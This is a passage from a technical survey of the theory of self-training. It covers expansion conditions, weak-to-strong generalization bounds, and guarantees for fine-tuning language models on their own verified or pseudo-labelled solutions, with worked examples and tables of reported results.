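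In *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced independence with a weaker condition. At any stage, the classifier for each view is confident about some positive examples and abstains on the rest. Their version of expansion requires the probability that exactly one classifier is confident to be at least ε times the probability that both are or the probability that neither is, whichever is smaller. This ensures that there are examples one classifier can label to train the other. They call the condition necessary "in some sense", since co-training can stall if the confident sets do not expand.

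Balcan and colleagues give an example in which the two views are the same list of d numbers, except that one randomly chosen number is redrawn. The views are far from independent, but the expansion condition holds with ε proportional to 1/d. If the views were independent, one round would be enough, because even a tiny confident set leads to nearly the whole class. With expansion, labels may take many rounds to spread, and Balcan and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/ε and only logarithmically as the target error shrinks.

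Their proof assumes that the classifiers are never "confident but wrong", so no wrong label enters the training set. Wei and colleagues allow wrong labels but require expansion by a factor greater than 3. Their setting also needs only one description of each example. An example and a random neighbour serve as the two views, although they are highly correlated. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) notes that the earlier analyses do not explain why related methods work with a single view, a limitation that this setting addresses.

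### Linear classifiers on Gaussian mixtures

Stronger assumptions about the data allow more exact predictions. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020) studies two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, that follow Gaussian distributions around opposite centres. The best classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the line between the centres. The student multiplies each example by its pseudo-label and averages the results, and its boundary is perpendicular to that average.

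Let α be the cosine of the angle between the pseudo-labeller's direction and the best one, and σ the standard deviation of the noise, with each centre at distance 1 from the origin. The pseudo-labeller's error is Q(α/σ), where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With unlimited unlabelled data and no confidence threshold, their formula for the angle θ between the student's direction and the best one becomes:

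cot θ = [1 − 2Q(α/σ) + σαΛ] / [σΛ√(1 − α²)], where Λ = √(2/π) · exp(−α²/(2σ²))

If σ is 0.75 and α is 0.5, the pseudo-labeller is wrong 25.2% of the time. One round reduces this to 12.3% and a second to 9.4%, while the best possible classifier is wrong 9.1% of the time. The student trains on every wrong label, but it can only choose one direction, so it cannot fit each label separately.

Oymak and Gulcu found that, with limited data, three rounds of training on fresh unlabelled examples each time could do noticeably better than many rounds on the same examples, which can leave the model stuck at a worse classifier. They link this to *confirmation bias*, in which training a model on its own wrong predictions strengthens them. Rejecting low-confidence labels also helped, especially when unlabelled examples were scarce.

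In *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) cover a wider family of symmetric distributions. They prove that if the initial error is below a fixed constant, self-training comes within ε of the lowest possible error using roughly d/ε² unlabelled examples. If the classes are far enough apart, a number of labelled examples proportional to d is enough to train the initial classifier, regardless of ε. For Gaussian noise, however, the limit on the initial error is at most about 0.16%, far below the error of what most people would call a weak learner. Constants in such proofs are often much stricter than practice requires, and the 25.2% example above suggests that this one is too.

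*The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) analyses many rounds of self-training using a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. With few rounds, the best approach is to train on relatively reliable, nearly all-or-nothing labels and change the classifier substantially each time. With many rounds, small changes and *soft* labels, which are probabilities instead of definite classes, work better. When one class is much rarer than the other, ordinary self-training still improves the initial classifier but falls well short of training on true labels. The boundary's position becomes badly scaled relative to its direction. Takahashi largely closes this gap by keeping the initial classifier's bias term, which shifts the boundary, and by moving gradually from soft to definite labels.

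### When a premise fails

Expansion fails if part of a class is isolated. Suppose 5% of the dog photographs form a group with no neighbours outside it, and the pseudo-labeller labels all of them as cats. A student that also labels them as cats gives neighbouring photographs the same label and matches every pseudo-label in the group, so the training objective does not favour a correction. More photographs from the same distribution would not help.

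Without separation, labels spread from one class to another. Balcan and colleagues simulated this with a graph in which each cluster in one view connected to three in the other, and a small share of the connections crossed between classes. Positive labels first spread mainly through the positive class, and accuracy rose. The few that had crossed into the negative class then spread through it in the same way, and accuracy fell. This happened when 10%, 1% or 0.1% of connections crossed, though later at the lower rates. Stopping early would avoid much of the damage, but knowing when to stop requires an independent measure of accuracy.

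Oymak and Gulcu describe a more extreme case in which the two classes form a single Gaussian cloud with no gap between them. A linear student trained by least squares then learns the same boundary as the pseudo-labeller, whatever the confidence threshold. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, improves the student here because it favours the direction in which the data vary most, which also separates the classes in this case. They also give an example where the widest gap in the data cuts across both classes. Without labels, self-training can place the boundary in that gap instead of between the classes.

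The pseudo-labeller must also start out accurate enough. If a class is fully connected and 60% of its examples have the same wrong label, a consistent student fits the pseudo-labels best by mislabelling the entire class. The theorems exclude such cases by limiting the initial error. Frei and colleagues describe a similar condition in earlier work on misleading features, such as a background that happens to accompany one class. Self-training can learn to ignore such a feature if the initial classifier relies on it only slightly.

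Dropping the consistency penalty makes the pseudo-labeller an optimal solution, since it fits all its own labels. Oymak and Gulcu show that a model can reduce its training loss towards zero by multiplying all its scores by a growing constant, which makes it more confident without changing any labels. In practice, limits on the weights or on training time can prevent this.

Wei and colleagues prove that consistency can recover the classes without pseudo-labels if every set of up to half a class expands by some factor above 1 and the classifier uses every label often enough. The classifier's error is then at most a small multiple of the separation error, but consistency doesn't determine which group is called "dog" and which is called "cat". Pseudo-labels supply those names, but most of the information about where the classes divide comes from the neighbourhoods. For photographs, people supply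 part of that information when they choose the permitted changes, because they already know that a cropped picture of a dog still shows a dog.

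## Whether expansion holds for generated solutions

Wei and colleagues' theorem assumes that every example has a pseudo-label, but in filtered fine-tuning many questions have none because no sampled answer passes the filter. Counting those questions as wrongly labelled does not help much, since the theorem would then require labels for more than two-thirds of the questions in every class. The closest result without this limit is a theorem about classifiers in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024). Extending it to written solutions takes several steps that rest only on analogy.

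### A theorem that allows abstention

Lang and colleagues consider a student that learns from a weaker teacher, which may leave some examples unlabelled. *Pseudo-label correction* occurs when the student is more accurate than the teacher on the examples the teacher labelled. *Coverage expansion* occurs when the student also does well on the examples the teacher left unlabelled. Coverage here means the share of examples with a label, not the probability that a starting model gives to correct answers.

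Within a single class, a labelled example is *good* if its label is right and *bad* if its label is wrong. The share of bad examples, e, must be below one half. The theorem requires that if a set makes up a share s of the good examples, the bad examples among its neighbours make up a share greater than c · s of all bad examples. Sets with s below a cutoff q are exempt. Since c compares shares of two different groups, it cannot exceed 1, whereas Wei and colleagues need a factor above 3. The requirement applies only to sets that some possible student labels correctly and robustly. A student is *robust* at an example if it gives nearly all of the example's neighbours the same label.

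Suppose the student is right and robust on 90% of the good examples, and c is 0.85. Those examples have neighbours among at least 76.5% of the bad ones. The student gives these neighbours the same label, so it is right about them even though their pseudo-labels are wrong. Let D be the share of labelled examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and u the share at which it is not robust. If D and u are not too large, then:

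error on labelled examples ≤ D + e(1 − 3c/2) + u · 2e/(1 − 2e)

Without expansion, the best available bound on the student's error is D + e. A student that is always right has D = e. When D = e and u = 0, the theorem guarantees an improvement on the teacher only if c exceeds two-thirds.

The argument for unlabelled examples is similar. Let w be the share of them that a robust student gets wrong. It is then also wrong about their good neighbours, where it disagrees with correct labels. Where it is right about unlabelled examples, it is also right about their bad neighbours, where it disagrees with wrong labels. If the unlabelled examples expand to both groups by the factor c, the total disagreement is at least c · w(1 − e) + c · (1 − w)e. This cannot exceed D, which limits w. With u′ for the share of unlabelled examples at which the student is not robust, and again provided that D and u′ are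 small enough, the full bound is:

error on unlabelled examples ≤ max{q, (D − ce)/(c(1 − 2e))} + u′ · (1 − e)/(1 − 2e)

Neither bound requires the teacher to label any minimum share of the examples.

The definition of robustness is also more lenient than in earlier work. Wei and colleagues require *adversarial* robustness, under which a single variation with a different label makes a classifier inconsistent at an example. A language model would rarely achieve this, since there is usually some odd phrasing that changes its answer. Lang and colleagues allow a proportion η of the neighbours to differ, so the student only needs to be robust on average. If an average of 2% of neighbours get a different label, at most 10% of examples can have more than 20% of their neighbours differ. With e at 10%, this adds at most 2.5 percentage points to the first bound. In exchange, neighbourhoods must stay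 large after the removal of any connections that carry up to a proportion η of the total weight, so the expansion cannot depend on a few weak connections.

### The check on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested their conditions on 50,000 film reviews, half of them for training. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review negative if "horrible" occurred more often than "incredible" and positive if the reverse. Otherwise it abstained, so only 6% of reviews got a label. The student was a linear classifier that used numerical summaries of each review from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model.

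The researchers used paraphrases as neighbours. To connect a bad review to a good one, they used a paraphrasing model to remove the misleading word and then had GPT-4 write in the other one, so that "an incredible burden" became "a horrible burden". The measured expansion is roughly the share of bad reviews whose rewrites the student classifies correctly, divided by the share of good reviews it classifies correctly. The theorem depends on the set that expands least, which is intractable to find, so they instead trained five students on different subsets of the data and took the lowest ratio.

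| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion, good to bad | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error on labelled reviews | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Student's error on unlabelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The bounds come from tighter versions of the theorems and leave out the terms for lack of robustness. They predict correction for negative reviews, where it clearly occurred. They don't predict it for positive reviews, where the student's error of 0.35 was slightly higher than the teacher's. However, that error comes from the worst of five runs. Average accuracy on positive reviews rose from 67.1% to 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so it is fairer to say there was no clear change than that there was no correction. Two classes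 in one dataset are also too few to show that expansion and correction generally go together.

Coverage expansion was more striking. Trained on the 6% of reviews that mention one word more than the other, the student classified 81.8% of all test reviews correctly, compared with 89.4% for the same classifier trained on true labels. A second student, which only counted words, reproduced the rule exactly, classified every unlabelled review as negative, and scored 50.1%. Both students were trained on the same reviews and labels, so the difference came from how each represents a text.

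Wei and colleagues' condition can fail where this one holds. As restated, it requires bad examples to expand into good ones by a factor above e/(1 − e). The condition held for negative reviews, where the factor was 0.17 and had to exceed 0.12, but failed for positive reviews, where it was 0.32 and had to exceed 0.49.

### From labels to accepted solutions

The theorem has a natural reading for filtered fine-tuning:

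| In the theorem | In filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Example | Question |
| Teacher | Model and filter together |
| Abstention | Question with no accepted answer |
| Bad label | Wrong answer that the filter accepted |
| Neighbours | Rephrased questions, or questions that share a step |
| Robust student | Model whose answer does not depend on the wording |

The left column comes from a proved theorem, while the right column is an analogy to it. How much of the theorem applies to the analogy depends heavily on the choice of neighbours.

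Part of the theorem applies directly if rephrased questions are treated as neighbours. Lang and colleagues allow any division of the examples into groups with the same true label, so the phrasings of each problem can form their own group. For example, given 100 phrasings of one problem, the filter might accept the right answer for 60, a wrong answer for 10 and no answer for 30. If the phrasings are well connected, a robust student that fits most of the accepted answers should answer all 100 correctly.

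But that is little more than a vote across phrasings. If no phrasing of a problem has an accepted answer, there is no answer to spread, and if most phrasings have the same wrong answer, the condition on e fails. Developers hope that solving some problems will help the model solve different ones, but rephrasings do not connect different problems.

Questions with different answers can share steps. "What is 15% of 80?" and "What does an £80 coat cost after a 15% discount?" both require 15% of 80, but the answers are 12 and 68. A student that gave these neighbours the same answer as a label would be wrong on at least one. The label would have to be the shared method instead, and the theorem would need a new proof for such labels. *CC-LEARN* (2025) uses the same intuition when it trains models by reinforcement learning on groups of questions that share a reasoning path, but it does not test for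 expansion. Training on one question may also affect another simply because it changes the same parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines this possibility without using any notion of neighbouring questions.

### Small changes that alter the answer

Unlike cropping a photograph, changing one number in a question usually changes the answer. A train that covers 60 kilometres in two hours travels at 30 kilometres an hour, and one that takes three hours travels at 20. These questions differ by a single word, so any neighbourhood based on similar wording would join questions with different answers. Separation then fails, and making the student more consistent across neighbours leads it to make more mistakes.

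Restricting neighbours to exact paraphrases restores separation in principle, but something must still ensure that each paraphrase keeps the meaning. In the film-review check, a classifier trained on true labels rejected rewrites that appeared to change the sentiment, so the neighbourhoods contained information that the teacher lacked. If a rewriting model drops a condition from a mathematics problem, it creates a false neighbour, and even a small share of these can cancel the gain that Wei and colleagues' theorem guarantees.

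### No term for consistency

The fine-tuning loss never compares the model's answers to two phrasings of a problem, so unlike the loss in Wei and colleagues' theorem, it does not penalise inconsistency. Lang and colleagues' bounds apply to any robust student, whether or not it was trained with an explicit penalty. Ordinary training on film reviews produced a student that at least behaved as if it were robust.

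There is less reason to expect this of reasoning models. *CC-LEARN* describes inconsistent reasoning on paraphrased or logically equivalent questions as a common problem, and cites evidence that larger models are not automatically more consistent. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for arithmetic. The study located the circuit (the internal components that do the calculation) in the format a model handled best, then measured how strongly three verbal formats engaged it. This predicted which formats would be harder for the model and which individual problems it would solve, and the model's ability did not carry over to a new format when the circuit did not.

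Two questions with the same meaning can therefore be far apart for the model. Training on accepted answers in one format may leave the model's answers in the other unchanged. In that case u′ would be large, and the theorem would give no useful guarantee for the other format.

### Why a model's own mistakes are easy to fit

The student in the film-review test could not easily copy the teacher, because its representation of a review reflected the whole text and the teacher used two words. In *weak-to-strong training*, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, this kind of difference can be the source of the gain. For predicting real numbers with squared error, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that:

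student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The misfit is the student's average squared distance from the teacher's labels after training. The proof assumes that the set of possible students contains the true function and is convex, so the average of any two possible students is also a possible student. Training finds the student in this set closest to the teacher. Moving from a point outside a convex set to the closest point inside reduces the squared distance to every member of the set, including the true function, by at least the squared length of the move, which here is the misfit.

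*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the usual −log p loss. Because real neural networks do not form a convex set, the paper also proves a version for mixtures of k strong models, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removes the convexity assumption and again finds that a greater misfit can indicate a larger gain if a residual term is small.

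A model can represent its own labels exactly, so if it trains on them, the misfit can fall to zero, and the guaranteed gain falls with it. Expansion also gives no guarantee of a gain if the pseudo-labels are the model's most frequent answers and the model gives every phrasing of a question the same answer. No good question then has a bad neighbour, so c is zero. On this reading, self-labelling can correct mistakes only where the model's answers depend on the wording, and only if training makes them depend on it less. This follows from the definitions, though neither Lang and colleagues nor the papers on misfit apply their results to a model trained on its own labels.

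Sampling makes the problem worse. If the model gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time, its loss on that answer before training starts is 0.51, compared with 9.2 for an answer it gives once in 10,000 attempts. A filter can only accept wrong answers that the model has produced, and most of those are the frequent ones, which are the easiest to fit. The same answers might be hard for a different student to reconcile with the rest of its training data.

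Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, trace the gain to particular examples. They assume that some examples contain an easy clue that both models can use, some contain a hard clue that only the strong model can use, and some contain both. The weak teacher uses the easy clue to correctly label the examples that have both. The strong student can learn the hard clue from those labels and apply it where the easy clue is absent. They build on the expansion theorem to prove a bound for the examples with only the hard clue. In a synthetic test, the student struggled when few examples had both clues. Its accuracy rose quickly as the number of these examples grew, and finally approached that of a model trained on true labels.

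Their argument assumes that the teacher cannot use the hard clue at all. This asymmetry disappears when the teacher and student are the same model. Expert iteration reverses it, because a search or a proof checker makes the teacher stronger than the student, so the student does not have to correct the teacher.

A failed experiment fits this account. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) fine-tuned a small vision-language model on labels it generated itself. The model wrote seven chains of reasoning per example, and the most common answer became the label if it was frequent enough. Accuracy fell when the researchers repeated the process. They suggest that the seven chains were too similar, so training reinforced the model's early mistakes, but they did not test this explanation directly.

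### Solutions as labels

The theorems assume that each example has one of k labels. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) represents the pseudo-label for a reasoning task as a chain of reasoning paired with an answer, and the proofs fail in two places for labels of this form.

First, the proofs count any disagreement with a correct label as a mistake. Two correct solutions to a problem may share almost no sentences, so a student can disagree with a correct solution and still be right. Comparing only final answers avoids this, but solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty argument then count as correct again. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) observes that most self-training methods assume a right answer means right reasoning, and trains a separate classifier to check the reasoning.

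Second, D in the bounds is the student's disagreement with the labels, and training is supposed to keep it low. Fine-tuning minimises a loss over every token (a word or part of a word) of the solution. If a solution has 300 tokens and the final answer takes up 3 of them, 99% of the terms in the loss are for other tokens. A model can therefore fit the accepted solutions quite well overall but often disagree with their final answers, or fit them poorly overall but usually agree with the answers. Treating each next token as the label would give a fixed list of classes again, but the neighbours would then be half-finished solutions, and it is hard to say which of them should have the same next token.

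### Adding the missing consistency

Some recent methods use rephrased questions in training, and *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does so most directly. A separate 32-billion-parameter model rewrites every question. The model in training then answers each version eight times, and the most common answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. This resembles co-training with the two phrasings as the two views, although one model answers both and will often misunderstand both in the same way. The method uses reinforcement learning (GRPO), so it is evidence about consistency in training but not about fine-tuning on accepted solutions.

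The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems solved after training on 7,500 questions from MATH. AMC is a set of competition problems.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3 8B: MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | Llama 3.2 3B: MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, original questions | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 46.8 | 78.8 | 20.5 |
| Majority vote, both versions | 80.2 | 93.5 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 80.5 | 21.8 |
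| Co-rewarding | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 50.2 | 79.5 | 23.8 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 47.0 | 77.9 | 22.1 |

Co-rewarding did better than plain majority voting in all six comparisons. Part of the gain came from training on more phrasings, since majority voting on both versions without exchanging labels closed nearly all of the gap for Qwen3 on GSM8K and about a third of it on MATH500. Exchanging labels added between 0.2 and 2.2 points in five comparisons and lowered the score by about 1 point in the sixth. Training on true answers scored lower than Co-rewarding in four of the six, so differences of this size are poor evidence about label quality.

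On a second set of about 14,000 questions, training with exchanged labels still collapsed. The 8-billion-parameter model finished with 88.0% on GSM8K, below the 91.7% for majority voting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those questions were harder to rephrase in varied ways. A more basic reason may be that a model that answers 0 to everything is perfectly consistent across phrasings, so exchanging labels would reward it fully. In one of their examples, a model trained by majority voting worked out the correct answer, 142, and then gave its final answer as 0. Such a student would fit the pseudo-labels poorly in Wei and colleagues' theorem, where they are fixed before the student trains, but in Co-rewarding they change with the model.

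A second version of the method comes closer to fixed labels by taking majority answers from a slowly changing copy of the model. It uses no rephrased questions. On the larger question set, where consistency across phrasings had not helped, the slower-changing labels kept training stable, and the model reached 94.0% on GSM8K.

*Self-Harmony* (2025) instead uses consistency to choose the label. It scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its frequencies under the original question and a reframed one, 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁). Suppose one answer has frequencies of 0.7 and 0.1, and another has 0.3 and 0.4. A pooled vote would choose the first, with an average of 0.40 against 0.35. The harmonic mean is higher for the second, at 0.34 against 0.18. In four comparisons, labels chosen this way were more accurate than majority votes by 3 to 14 percentage points. An answer that the model gives under only one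 wording is plausibly a mistake of a kind that expansion could correct, but the rule does not help with mistakes that the model makes under both wordings.

### Measuring expansion on reasoning tasks

No one seems to have published a measurement of expansion for generated solutions. The closest result to coverage expansion comes from Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*. They train a model on per-token signals derived from solutions that agree with each other. After training, the model solved some problems that it had previously failed in all 32 attempts, and its majority votes became more accurate. They take this as a sign that training did more than make already likely answers likelier. However, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 52% chance of failing 32 times in a row, so the model may have been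 able to solve some of these problems before training.

The film-review procedure could be adapted by treating rephrasings of a problem as neighbours. Researchers would collect many phrasings of each problem, use reference answers to identify which pseudo-labels are correct, and train several students on different subsets. They would then compare each student's accuracy on correctly labelled phrasings with its accuracy on correctly labelled neighbours of the mislabelled ones. Problems whose phrasings all have the same wrong label would have to be counted separately, because expansion cannot correct them. If most accepted errors were of that kind, the theorem would be of little use even within a single problem. Testing whether correct solutions to some problems help correct wrong solutions to others would first require a definition of expansion in which neighbours can have different answers.

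## Guarantees when the verifier is correct

A correct verifier keeps wrong answers out of the training set, so training no longer has to correct them. The main danger then is a shortage of data. A model that solves 5% of its questions gets about 50 accepted answers from 1,000 attempts, which may be too few to teach it to solve new questions. The ideal update leaves out this danger because it assumes unlimited samples. Liu and colleagues analyse the same loop with a limited number of questions and prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy after one round and after several.

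### One round with limited data

In this setup, developers draw n questions at random. The model makes up to m attempts at each question, and the first accepted answer goes into the training set. Developers discard questions with no accepted answer. Training then picks whichever model in a finite set Π makes the N accepted answers most probable.

A question with acceptance rate a(x) contributes an answer with probability 1 − (1 − a(x))^m. Let Z be the average of this probability over all questions and α its smallest value. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

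accuracy on new questions ≥ 1 − (Z/α) · √(2 ln(|Π|/δ) / N)

Here |Π| is the number of models in the set, and δ is the risk that the guarantee fails. The proof has four steps.

1. The ideal target is the old model with its wrong answers removed. Liu and colleagues assume that Π contains this target.
2. By a standard result on maximum likelihood, the chosen model is close to the target on average. Its squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/N.
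3. The target never gives a wrong answer, so the new model can only be wrong to the extent that it differs from the target. Its error rate is at most the square root of the bound in step 2.
4. That error rate is an average over the questions in the accepted data, which contain too many easy ones. The factor Z/α corrects for this.

Unlike the ideal update, this bound covers new questions. A lookup table that stores a separate answer for every question would need an enormous Π, making the bound useless. If Π is small compared with the amount of data, a model that fits the accepted answers must have learned something that carries over to other questions.

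### The tilt towards easy questions

In the earlier example, half the questions have an acceptance rate of 0.9 and half have a rate of 0.1. With one attempt per question, 90% of the accepted data come from the easy half. A model that is wrong on 1% of such data could have all its errors on hard questions, where its error rate would be 10%. Its error rate on the original even mixture would then be 5%, which is higher than 1% by the factor Z/α = 0.5/0.1 = 5.

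With up to ten attempts, an easy question almost always contributes an answer, and a hard one does so 65% of the time. The split between easy and hard questions becomes 61 to 39, and Z/α falls to about 1.27. N also rises from about 500 to 826 per 1,000 questions because more questions contribute. Together, these changes shrink the error term about fivefold.

The extra attempts are a good use of samples here. Stopping at the first success takes about 3.8 attempts per question on average. If the developers instead used those attempts on 3.8 times as many questions, with one attempt each, the error term would only halve, because Z/α would still be 5.

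### From one round to the next

A single question with an acceptance rate near zero makes α tiny and the one-round bound useless. In their analysis of several rounds, Liu and colleagues therefore assume that all but a small share γ of the questions have an acceptance rate of at least c times the average, for some constant c between 0 and 1. They count the rest as failures. The factor Z/α then becomes 1/c.

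They also consider only one attempt per question. A model with accuracy x then gets about nx accepted answers, and substituting this for N gives a map from the accuracy before a round to the guaranteed accuracy after it:

F(x) = 1 − γ − A/√(x − b)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | Accuracy before the round, or a lower bound on it | 0.05 at the start |
| γ | Share of questions with unusually low acceptance rates | 0.02 |
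| A | (1/c) · √(2 ln(\|Π\|/δ) / n), the effect of limited data | 0.1 |
| b | √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n)), an allowance for bad luck in the number of accepted answers | 0 |

The risk that the allowance b is too small is δ′, so the guarantee for t rounds holds with probability at least 1 − t(δ + δ′). Applying F repeatedly gives the guarantee after each round:

| Starting accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
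|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | None | None | None |
| 0.05 | 0.533 | 0.843 | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| 0.95 | 0.877 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

The improvement comes from a feedback loop in which a better model produces more accepted answers to train on in the next round. At 5% accuracy, the model gets 50 accepted answers per 1,000 questions; at 53%, it gets about 530, and the error term falls from 0.45 to 0.14. Reaching 0.843 in a single round would take nearly 11 times as many questions as one ordinary round, whereas two ordinary rounds take twice as many.

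The loop stalls at an accuracy near 0.873, where F(x) = x. Even a perfect model would get at most n accepted answers, so the error term cannot fall below A. The other solution of F(x) = x, about 0.011, is the starting threshold. If the model starts below it, the first round yields so little data that the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the starting accuracy. Quadrupling the number of questions halves A, which raises the upper limit to about 0.928 and lowers the starting threshold to about 0.003. If A is above about 0.37, no starting accuracy leads to a guaranteed improvement.

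### How far the bound explains the experiments

Liu and colleagues ran three rounds with six open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on easy problems from DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of exercises grouped by type.

| Model | GSM8K: before | After | DeepMind Mathematics: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 18.9 | 36.1 |
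| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.1 | 5.6 | 37.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.4 | 13.6 | 55.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1 | 20.2 | 74.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.5 | 30.7 | 85.1 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The models with the lowest scores on GSM8K did not improve, and neither did the one that had almost nothing left to learn on DeepMind Mathematics. This fits the map's general shape. More data helped, as expected. Qwen3 8B fell from 27.5% to 23.5% with 600 GSM8K questions per round, but rose to 30.7% with 2,400. Allowing up to 16 attempts per question raised the final score to 32.9%.

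Starting accuracy alone explains much less. Llama 3.2 1B started at 18.9% on DeepMind Mathematics and gained 17 percentage points, while Qwen2.5 7B started at 18.1% on GSM8K and gained only 2. With the same constants, the map would give them nearly the same guarantee. DeepMind Mathematics exercises of one type probably resemble each other more than GSM8K problems do, so training on one accepted answer helps the model solve more of the other exercises. The theory can account for this difference only through its constants, which nobody has measured.

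The guarantee almost certainly does not apply to these runs. With 2,400 questions, a 5% risk of failure, γ = 0.02, and the most favourable values for the other constants (c = 1 and b = 0), any improvement is guaranteed only if Π contains fewer than about 2^237 models. Fifteen 16-bit parameters already define more models than that, and the smallest model in the table has about a billion parameters. Liu and colleagues defend a small Π with evidence that fine-tuning effectively explores far fewer dimensions than a model has parameters, but fifteen dimensions would be very few.

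The assumption about acceptance rates can also fail. Suppose a model always solves 5% of the questions and never solves the rest. Its average accuracy is 5%, but γ is 0.95, so the map guarantees nothing. A model that solves every question 5% of the time has the same accuracy but satisfies the assumption perfectly. The theory also requires that Π contain the ideal target in every round and that training find the best model in Π, neither of which is guaranteed in real fine-tuning.

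The map gives only a lower bound. For a model at 0.95, that bound is 0.877, so the model could get worse, stay the same or improve. The decline of Qwen3 32B on easy problems is therefore consistent with the theory, but the theory did not predict it.

### Coverage and the choice of questions

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses *sequence-level coverage* to determine how many attempts it takes to find correct solutions. A starting model has sequence-level coverage with parameter C if, on every question, it gives a probability of at least 1/C to the full solution that an ideal model would write. This is stricter than requiring an acceptance rate of at least 1/C, because a model may often reach the right answer through a different solution.

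C can grow quickly with the length of the solution. If the starting model gives each of 300 correct tokens a probability of 99%, the whole solution has a probability of about 5%, so C is about 20. At 98% per token, C is about 430, and at 95% it is nearly 5 million.

Their basic method resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It draws C · ln(4nC/δ) solutions per question, where n is the number of questions and δ the risk of failure. With 1,000 questions, a C of 1,000 and a 5% risk, that is about 18 times C. It then discards duplicates, solutions with wrong answers and solutions with a probability below 1/C. Finally, it picks the model that writes one of the surviving solutions on as many training questions as possible. To reach an error rate of ε, the method needs:

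- about d/ε questions
- about dC/ε sampled solutions

These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors. The Natarajan dimension d measures how flexible the set of possible models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which one can choose two different outputs per input and find, for every combination of those outputs, a model in the set that produces it. It is at most the base-2 logarithm of |Π|. The figures imply that poor coverage hardly affects the number of questions needed, but the amount of sampling grows in proportion to C.

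This result also needs strong assumptions. Each question must have one correct final answer, the models must be deterministic, and the set must contain a model that is always right. In return, doubling the number of questions halves the error, while halving it in Liu and colleagues' bound takes four times as much data.

Choosing questions adaptively reduces the amount of sampling needed from dC/ε to about dC + d/ε. The algorithm uses *boosting*, which combines many mediocre models into an accurate one. It trains a model to only 75% accuracy, uses the verifier to find questions that the earlier models tend to get wrong, and trains another model with more weight on those questions. The models then vote on the final answer.

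The adaptive method needs fewer samples because each model trains on only about d questions, and only these require a long search for a correct solution. For the other questions, the verifier just checks the current models' answers. If C is 1,000 and the target error is 1%, the basic method needs about 100,000d samples and the adaptive one about 1,100d. However, the adaptive method produces a group of voting models instead of a single model. It also always samples from the original model, whereas expert iteration samples from the latest one. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open how improving coverage from round to round would change the result.

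Good coverage has to come from earlier training. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that ordinary next-token training tends to provide it, as long as the training data contain suitable answers. They measure poor coverage by the probability that an answer drawn from the target distribution is at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model. This probability can be low even if a few answers are poorly covered. If developers draw roughly N samples and keep the best, their success rate falls short of the target's by at most about this probability.

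Chen and colleagues also found that coverage sometimes worsened in a graph reasoning task even as the usual training measure, the KL divergence between the training distribution and the model, fell steadily. Developers who choose a starting model by its loss may therefore get one that produces fewer correct solutions.

### When the model solves nothing

None of these methods can learn from a question that the model never solves. The algorithm in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* gives up on questions without coverage. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* that splitting such questions into shorter ones can help for a simple kind of computation. The computation starts from a given state and, at each of T steps, applies the same unknown rule to the current state and the next input. The model has to predict the final state.

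Suppose a model gets a block of 10 steps right half the time. To solve a 200-step problem, it must get 20 blocks right in a row, which happens about once in a million attempts. But if a verifier can check the state after each block, the model can retry a failed block before moving on, and needs about 40 block attempts on average. The algorithm trains on solutions built this way. The number of samples it needs depends on coverage of a short block rather than the whole problem, so it doesn't grow exponentially with length.

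The result relies on any section of a long computation being a valid short problem, and on the verifier being able to check intermediate results. Proofs that break into separate lemmas may come close to this, but with only a reference answer to a mathematics problem, the verifier can check just the last line.

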